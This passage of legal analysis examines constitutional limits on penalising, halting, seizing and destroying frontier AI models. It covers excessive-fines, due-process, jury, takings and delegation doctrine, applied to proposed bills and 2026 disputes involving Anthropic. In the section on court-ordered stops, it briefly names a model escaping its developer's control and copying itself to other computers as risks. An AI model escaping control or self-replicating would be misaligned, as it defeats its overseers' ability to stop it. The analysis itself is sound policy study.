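Courts have been somewhat more willing to limit fines. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the government sought to keep all of the $357,144 in cash that Hosep Bajakajian had failed to report when he tried to fly out of Los Angeles. The money was lawfully his, and the Supreme Court held that taking all of it would violate the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines. The Court compared the sum with the seriousness of the offence, for which the maximum fine under the sentencing guidelines was $5,000, and found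 that his failure to report the cash had caused little harm. *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019), which concerned a Land Rover seized from a small-time heroin dealer, confirmed that the ban applies to states. The ban also covers civil penalties that are partly meant as punishment.

Due process sets another, older limit on penalties. In *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Williams* (1919), a railway had overcharged two sisters by 66 cents each, and Arkansas law let each recover a penalty of $75, about 114 times as much. The Supreme Court upheld the awards, holding that a statutory penalty is invalid only if it is "wholly disproportioned to the offense and obviously unreasonable". The Court weighed the penalty against the harm to the public rather than each sister's loss, because a railway has countless chances to overcharge passengers.

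Minnesota's law shows how quickly a penalty per use can grow. If the state proved that customers had used a company's software to nudify people 1,000 times, the maximum would be:

1,000 uses × $500,000 = $500 million

The state could ask for less, but a court would need something to compare the total with. In Minnesota, someone who spreads a private sexual image without consent is usually guilty of a gross misdemeanour, with a maximum fine of $3,000. The company's maximum for each use is about 167 times that. But a federal statute lets people sue anyone who discloses their intimate images without consent for $150,000 each, or $150 million for 1,000 victims. The seriousness of the offence also helps the state, and the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) pointed out to the court that xAI has conceded that Minnesota has a compelling interest in this area.

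It would matter a great deal whether a court looks at the total penalty or the penalty for each use. In 2019, the Colorado Supreme Court held that judges should assess each day's fine separately when a motel owner had gone without workers' compensation insurance for years. By that method, $500,000 might be defensible for a humiliating fake of a real woman but absurd for a picture she made of herself. The Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota, looked at the total in *Golan v. FreeEats.com* (2019), where a company had made about 3.2 million illegal automated calls to promote a film and the statute set damages at $500 a call. The court agreed that the resulting $1.6 billion was unconstitutional under the 1919 test and approved $10 a call, or $32.4 million. A company facing $500 million in penalties in Minnesota would rely on that case first.

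The federal testing bill, S. 2938, raises the same problem, except that its fines add up by the day instead of by the use. The minimum is $1 million a day, so a judge could not go below that for an honest mistake without holding the fine unconstitutional.

A fine based on revenue grows with the size of the company, whereas a fine per use can turn one bad product decision into thousands of violations. Anthropic has proposed civil penalties tied to a company's global annual revenue, with harsher ones for repeat violations, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments*. The European Union's AI Act caps fines at 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, as Ganglani notes.

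### Dissolving the company and banning its staff

The "corporate death penalty" in the Sanders–Casar bill would cancel a company's charter and permanently end its business, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Federal judges can already order a business dissolved under the main racketeering statute, and the sentencing guidelines direct them to set a fine large enough to take all the assets of an organisation that exists mainly to commit crimes. An AI lab with millions of lawful customers would argue that it is nothing like a criminal front.

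The ban on excessive fines might not help the lab, because it covers payments to the government as punishment, and a company can dissolve without handing its assets to the Treasury. The ban would apply if the government took the assets. In *Alexander v. United States* (1993), the government had seized a Minnesota chain of adult bookshops and cinemas, along with nearly $9 million, after a jury found seven items obscene. The Supreme Court held that the forfeiture was a punishment for past crimes, not a prior restraint, even though most of the seized stock was lawful. It sent the case back to decide whether the forfeiture was excessive.

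Dissolution is hard to reverse after a mistaken conviction. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron, was convicted in 2002 of persuading employees to destroy documents and stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions had not required proof that the firm knew it was doing wrong. By then almost nothing was left of the firm, which had employed about 85,000 people. Congress should therefore delay any dissolution until the appeals are over.

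The bill's ten-year ban on working in the industry is easier to defend, because courts have long accepted such bans for bankers, doctors and others. In the closest precedent, three executives of Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, pleaded guilty to a minor offence that required no proof of knowledge, and the government then excluded them from federal health programmes for 12 years. In 2012 a federal appeals court held that the exclusion was lawful in principle but that officials had not adequately explained its length. In 1985 the Supreme Court let a disgraced investment adviser keep publishing his newsletter, reading the licensing law narrowly to avoid a First Amendment problem. An AI ban would likewise need to make clear that barred engineers remain free to write about AI.

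### Who decides a civil penalty

A criminal defendant can insist on a jury, but agencies have often imposed civil fines through their own judges. The Supreme Court restricted this practice in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024). The Securities and Exchange Commission had fined George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, $300,000 for fraud after an in-house hearing. The Court held, six to three, that the Seventh Amendment entitled him to a jury because the agency sought a punitive sum for a wrong that closely resembled traditional fraud.

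The ruling did not overturn a 1977 decision that lets the government fine employers in-house for breaking workplace safety rules, which had no equivalent in the old common law. Later cases have depended on whether the government's claim resembles a common-law one. In 2025 the Third Circuit upheld the Federal Aviation Administration's in-house fine of $1,900 against a company whose paint had leaked in transit. The same year it ruled for a New Jersey farm that the Labor Department had penalised in-house over its treatment of foreign workers, because the dispute resembled a breach-of-contract case.

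A fine for exceeding a computing threshold looks more like the one in the paint case, and a fine for misleading the new AI department about a model looks more like the one in *Jarkesy*. Congress can avoid the uncertainty by requiring the department to sue in federal court, where a jury would decide whether the company broke the law and the judge could then set the fine. If the daily fine in S. 2938 is criminal, the jury would also have to find how many days the violation lasted, because the Supreme Court extended that requirement to criminal fines in 2012. States have more freedom because the Seventh Amendment does not bind them, though their own constitutions may guarantee a jury.

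### When the penalty itself burdens speech

A punishment that the Eighth Amendment allows can still make a law more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), an Alabama jury awarded a city official $500,000 over errors in a newspaper advertisement. The Supreme Court noted that the award was 1,000 times the state's maximum fine for criminal libel, and reasoned that fear of such sums would deter newspapers from printing true criticism as well as false. In 1997 the Court struck down a federal ban on indecent material online, partly because the threat of up to two years in prison would silence people who were unsure what the law banned.

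Rozenshtein made the same point about Minnesota's election deepfake law. He told Fortune that criminal penalties give social media companies an incentive to remove anything that might be a deepfake, and said he was "almost positive" that a court would strike the law down.

A severe penalty strengthens some developers' constitutional challenges more than others'. A 20-year sentence could easily deter a graduate student from publishing training code that is probably legal, or a website from hosting a harmless model that somebody might later retrain. They could cite the penalty as evidence that the ban suppresses more speech than necessary. A company that secretly trains a model to break into networks cannot point to much speech that the penalty deters, so it would have to rely on the rules about state of mind instead.

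## What process is owed before a model is stopped or destroyed?

An agency can end an AI project without charging anybody with a crime. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a company might lose its model to the new department without a trial. The company's protection would come from the due process clauses, which set very few limits on what the government may forbid but more on the procedures it uses.

### Why a right to build AI would probably fail

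In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the Supreme Court upheld, without dissent, an Oklahoma law that barred opticians from putting a customer's old lenses into new frames without a prescription from an eye specialist. Justice Douglas conceded that the law might be needless and wasteful in many cases, but suggested reasons the legislature could have had for it, such as getting more people to have their eyes examined.

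The Court went further in *Ferguson v. Skrupa* (1963). Kansas had made it a crime for anyone but a lawyer to run a debt-adjusting business, managing people's repayments for a fee. Skrupa lost his whole trade, and the Court upheld this law too. A company that Congress forbids to train frontier models would be in much the same position.

To get stricter review, the company would have to show that building AI is a fundamental right. Under the usual test, from *Washington v. Glucksberg* (1997), such a right must be deeply rooted in American history and tradition. Mark and Scher point out that the Court has applied this test inconsistently, setting it aside to recognise same-sex marriage in 2015 and relying on it to end the right to abortion in 2022. This inconsistency is unlikely to help the company, because the marriage case extended a right the Court already recognised, and no earlier case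 recognises a right to build machines.

Businesses occasionally win under the lenient test. In 2002 the Sixth Circuit struck down a Tennessee rule that only licensed funeral directors could sell coffins, because the court could find no purpose for the rule except protecting the directors from competition. An AI ban has an obvious safety purpose, so this argument would work only against something like an exemption written for the market leaders.

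A company that officials single out could also bring an equal protection claim. In 2000, the Supreme Court let Grace Olech sue an Illinois village that had demanded a 33-foot strip of her land before connecting her to the water supply, but only 15 feet from her neighbours. It did so because she alleged that the difference had no rational basis. Mark and Scher think an AI developer would very probably lose such a claim, but they advise regulators to keep evidence of each company's failings in case one licence applicant gets a worse result than the rest.

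### What a developer has to lose

The government owes a hearing only to people it deprives of life, liberty or property. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a Wisconsin university declined to renew a teacher's one-year contract and gave no reason. The Supreme Court held that the university owed him no hearing because he hoped for another year but had no "legitimate claim of entitlement" to it.

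Mark and Scher conclude from this that courts are unlikely to find a protected interest in a model that doesn't exist yet, although money already spent on its design might create one. They want Congress to specify when an entitlement begins. They also recommend licences that expire unless the company renews them, because an indefinite licence would create an indefinite entitlement.

This makes sense for a company applying for its first permit. But a company already training a model when the law changes has more property at stake. It owns or leases the chips and has contracts for the power, and an order to switch off the chips interferes with that property whatever the status of the unfinished model.

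Officials also need a better reason to take a permit away than to refuse one. Paul Bell, a Georgia clergyman, drove between three rural communities for his work. He was uninsured, so after a child rode her bicycle into the side of his car, the state moved to suspend his licence unless he put up money to cover a possible claim. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Georgia first had to give him a hearing on whether he might be liable.

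If Congress lets the department cancel a charter because a model has a banned ability, the hearing should probably be about whether the model has that ability, even if the company did nothing wrong. Mark and Scher read *Bell* to mean that an AI lab might be entitled to a hearing about its fault before it loses its licence. But Georgia had to consider liability in that case because its law existed to make sure that liable drivers could pay.

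The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs most federal agencies, already provides some of this protection. Before an agency withdraws a licence, it must give the holder written notice and a chance to comply, unless the violation was wilful or public safety requires faster action. These rules would cover an AI charter unless Congress wrote different ones.

Nobody is entitled to a personal hearing on the ban itself. In 1915 the Supreme Court rejected a Denver property owner's complaint that Colorado had raised every valuation in the city by 40 percent without a hearing, because a rule that affects everyone is a matter for elected officials. So a company could demand a hearing on whether its own run exceeded 10^25 operations, but not on whether runs above that number should be paused.

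### The three factors, applied to a training run

In the 1970s, officials stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after concluding that he was no longer disabled. He wanted a hearing before the payments ended. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled against him and set out what a court should weigh:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how much extra procedure would reduce it
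- the government's interest, including the cost of the extra procedure

Eldridge lost largely because doctors' reports can be judged on paper and because he could have a full hearing later and recover any benefits he was owed.

Suppose the department orders a company to halt a training run that will cost $500 million over 100 days, because testers think the model is learning to break into networks. The company's loss is large but limited, because developers save copies of the weights during a run and can resume from the last copy. If the company keeps paying for idle chips, a mistaken ten-day halt costs it about $50 million and shrinks its lead over competitors.

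The risk of a mistake depends on the reason for the order. Counting operations is mostly arithmetic, and exchanging documents would settle most disputes about it. A claim that a model has a dangerous ability is much easier to get wrong, and the company's engineers are often best placed to spot the error.

On the government's side, reading a reply costs almost nothing. The real cost is what might happen while officials wait for it. Judges do not do sums in these cases, but invented numbers show what the answer turns on. Say a two-day exchange of documents would cut the chance of a mistaken halt from 20 percent to 5 percent:

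average saving to the company = 15% × $50 million = $7.5 million

If waiting two days carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a cyberattack that does $1 billion in damage, the delay costs the public $100,000 on average, and the department should wait. If the chance is 1 in 100, the delay costs $10 million, and it should act first.

A court would probably want the department to send the company its evidence and read a quick written reply before an ordinary halt, and to hold a fuller hearing soon after it. The Supreme Court required roughly this in 1985 for public employees facing dismissal.

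### When officials may act first

Federal mining law requires inspectors to stop a surface mine at once if it puts the public in imminent danger. The Supreme Court upheld that power in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981). The statute specified what inspectors should look for and required an answer within five days when a mine operator asked for temporary relief.

The Court has also allowed seizures with much less at stake. In *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950), the Food and Drug Administration seized shipments of a food supplement eleven times before any hearing because it thought the booklet sold with it was misleading. Nobody thought the supplement was dangerous. The company complained that the seizures were ruining its business, but the Court held that a hearing at the later trial was enough.

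Mark and Scher cite an older case in which the Court let Chicago seize and destroy food it believed was rotten. They argue that uncontrollable AI is far more dangerous than bad food, so a court would let the government cancel a licence before giving the company a hearing. That seems right when the danger is imminent. But the size of a possible disaster does not by itself justify delaying the hearing, since a catastrophe that might happen in two years leaves plenty of time to hold one first.

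The process owed also depends on whether a warning would let the owner defeat the seizure. In 1974 the Supreme Court let Puerto Rico seize a yacht without notice after police found marijuana on board, partly because the owner could have sailed it away. In 1993 it held that the government should have given notice and a hearing before seizing a house in Hawaii, because a house can't be moved. A data centre can't easily be moved either, so officials can usually warn a company before they halt a training run. The case for acting without warning is stronger for a file of model weights than for the yacht, because a dishonest owner could copy the file to another country within hours of being warned.

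That justifies seizing the weights quickly, but hardly ever destroying them quickly. Weights do nothing in storage, so the department could keep a sealed copy until the courts had finished, whereas Chicago could not have kept the chicken fresh. Destroying the weights before a final ruling would make sense mainly if officials feared that someone would steal the sealed copy.

The bump stock ban shows what can go wrong when the government hurries. Bump stocks are attachments that let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. In 2018 the government decided that they counted as machine guns and gave owners 90 days to destroy them or hand them in. In 2024, more than five years after law-abiding owners had complied, the Supreme Court ruled that the machine gun statute did not cover bump stocks.

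The government has already stopped an AI model before discussing the matter with its developer. The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models. The order covered access by foreign nationals anywhere, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic took both models offline. Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive* reports that the order arrived on a Friday afternoon, in the same week that Anthropic had widely released Fable, and that the company disagreed with how the government had handled it.

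The department withdrew the order on 30 June, after 18 days, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. Orders that short are hard to challenge because they usually end before a judge can rule on whether the government should have given notice. Export control is also a poor model for a permanent system because Congress has exempted it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

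In 2026, two courts considered what process the government owes an AI developer it regards as a threat. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons. In late February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company a "supply chain risk" and barred military contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic sued in California and Washington, D.C., because the Pentagon relied on two different statutes.

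Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, partly on due process grounds. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) applied the *Mathews* factors. Lin found that the government had taken away a protected liberty by branding the company an adversary while also ending its right to compete for federal work. She did not need to decide whether it had also lost property.

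Lin's discussion of mistakes is the most useful part for a law on dangerous models. A four-page Pentagon memo claimed that Anthropic could disable or alter its model in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic presented uncontested evidence that it cannot reach or change a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The company could easily have explained this if asked. The government had no urgent reason not to ask, since the Pentagon tests every new model and decides when to use it. She held that Anthropic should at least have received notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer in writing.

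On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon could label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Judge Katsas found that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic had raised due process in this case too, but the court found no breach of the statute or the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In April, when the court refused to suspend the designation, it had contrasted a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with judges managing military supplies during a war. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, and the request was still pending in November.

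These rulings bear only indirectly on a ban. The Pentagon was choosing its own suppliers, and even Lin accepted that it could pick whichever AI vendor it liked. An order to halt a training run affects what a company does with its own computers for its own customers, which gives the company a stronger claim to be heard. But the D.C. Circuit's deference could matter more in practice than this difference. Congress often sends challenges to national security measures straight to that court, as it did with the TikTok law, so the court may well review orders from a new AI department.

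### A court order before the government can act

The summary from Sanders and Casar describes what their department would do to dangerous models but not the procedure it would follow. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. That bill, by contrast, would let the Commerce Department block a model's release or use only by petitioning a federal court and proving its case.

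The proof must show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). No other agency or official could suspend a model, which would apparently rule out a repeat of the June order unless a judge approved it.

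Safety advocates complained that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the bill made him "viscerally angry". Critics compared it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides some state laws.

Part of the problem is that a court order could come too late. Independent evaluators would have up to 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department, whose lawyers would then have to prepare a case and persuade a judge. A model copying itself to other computers could finish long before the judge ruled. But courts can move fast when the government has its evidence ready, as in the H-bomb case, when Judge Warren blocked the article the day after the government sued.

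The word "imminent" may be a bigger obstacle than the delay. Suppose testers show that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, but nobody knows of anyone who intends to use it. A judge could find the risk foreseeable but not imminent, and the model would stay on sale.

The Constitution does not require this much. Mine inspectors can close a dangerous mine without a judge's permission. Congress could let the department stop a model for, say, ten days on its own authority and require it to go to court for anything longer. That would answer most of the complaint about speed and still give the company a quick hearing before a judge who does not work for the department.

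### Models that already exist

The Constitution bars Congress and the states from passing ex post facto laws, which punish people for acts that were legal when they did them. If the Sanders–Casar bill became law tomorrow, prosecutors could not charge OpenAI for training Astra last summer.

Under the reasoning of *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), a company that built a model legally could commit a crime by leaving it on its servers the day after a ban on possessing it took effect. Sig Samuels had legally bought liquor for his Georgia home before the state made possession a crime, and the sheriff seized it. The Supreme Court held that the law was not retroactive, because it punished him for continuing to possess the liquor after the ban, not for having acquired it.

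A training run already under way when the pause took effect would raise a similar issue. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example would reach the bill's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 12 days. If the pause began on the eleventh day, the company would not yet have committed a crime, but it would have to stop the run before the end of the next day.

Private individuals have a better argument than companies. In *Lambert v. California* (1957), the Supreme Court overturned a woman's conviction for failing to register with the Los Angeles police as a felon, because she had done nothing except live in the city and had no reason to suspect that she had to register. A hobbyist with an old copy of a prohibited model on a spare disk could make a similar argument. Courts have rarely extended *Lambert*, so Congress would do better to give everyone a few months to delete any prohibited models they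 have.

### Does the government have to pay?

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Frontier models are so expensive that compensating their owners could cost the government billions of dollars. A duty to compensate would not normally invalidate the ban, though, because the remedy for a taking is money.

Mark and Scher leave this subject out of their analysis but warn that companies might have a claim for what they have invested. The oldest precedent is discouraging for the companies. Peter Mugler built a brewery in Kansas before the state banned alcohol, and the ban cut its value from $10,000 to about $2,500. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court held that the state owed him nothing, because it had only stopped him from using his property in a way it considered harmful. In 1928 the Court also let Virginia cut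 down privately owned cedar trees, without paying for their value, to protect nearby apple orchards from a disease the cedars carried. An order to delete a dangerous model looks much like the destruction of those trees.

The government is much more likely to have to pay if it keeps the property. To support raisin prices, the Agriculture Department required growers to hand over part of their crop, 47 percent in one year. The Supreme Court held in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) that this was a taking. If the AI department seized a model and then let the military run it, the developer could rely on *Horne*.

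Weights are also trade secrets, which the Court treated as property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the government safety data about its pesticides. The Court held that the company could claim a taking for data it submitted while a statute promised confidentiality, but not for data it submitted knowing that officials might disclose it. An AI company would probably have no takings claim if it handed over its weights to get a charter under a law that specified what the government could do with them.

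The government had similarly argued that the raisin growers accepted the programme by choosing to sell raisins. Chief Justice Roberts replied that a permit to sell dangerous pesticides is a special benefit, but "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." Developers would say that a model which drafts letters is more like raisins than pesticides, but that would be difficult to argue for a model that can design a pathogen.

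Congress could offer partial compensation for prompt surrender of a model, even where it does not have to pay. A company that expects nothing for its model has a reason to hide a copy, and the compensation might cost little compared with the harm a hidden copy could do.

### Can an agency decide what the crime is?

The Sanders–Casar department could change which training runs are illegal by changing the threshold for "advanced" AI. A developer could object that only Congress may create federal crimes. The Supreme Court allows an agency to fill in the details of a statute, including one with criminal penalties, if Congress provides an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency.

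The closest case is *Touby v. United States* (1991). Daniel and Lyrissa Touby had made a designer drug called Euphoria, which officials had banned under a power to outlaw new drugs temporarily. The Court unanimously upheld their convictions. Under the statute, officials had to find that the ban was necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to public safety, and they had to consider the drug's history, how widely people abused it and the risk to health. They also had to give 30 days' notice, and the ban expired after a year unless they extended it for six months. The Court did not decide whether Congress must give officials more guidance for rules that create crimes than for other rules, because this statute gave enough either way.

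The Court has struck down statutes for giving away too much of Congress's power only twice, both in 1935. One of those decisions overturned the convictions of the owners of a Brooklyn poultry business under a trade code that the President had approved with almost no guidance from Congress. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), opponents of a fee that funds telephone and internet service for rural and poor areas tried to revive this limit on delegation and lost, six to three. Justice Kagan wrote that Congress had made clear the policy it wanted and the limits of the agency's power.

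That helps an AI department, but the case concerned a charge on phone companies, not prison. The Court has also long held that an agency with more power needs more guidance from Congress. Justice Gorsuch dissented. In a 2019 case, he had objected to letting the Attorney General decide which past sex offenders had to register or face prison, and other justices might join him in a case involving a 20-year sentence.

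A threshold for training runs would probably survive a constitutional challenge if the statute explained what it was for. Congress could tell the secretary to keep it at the level where models become as capable as those trained with 10^25 operations in 2026. The threshold would then fall as methods improve, and a judge could check whether a change followed the instruction. Letting the secretary define "advanced" AI at will would be much riskier. S. 2938 avoids this problem by requiring Congress to approve a new definition.

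Lowering the threshold could also turn a lawful training run into a felony partway through. The department should give at least the 30 days' notice that the drug law required. For runs that last several months, exempting any that began under the old limit would be fairer.
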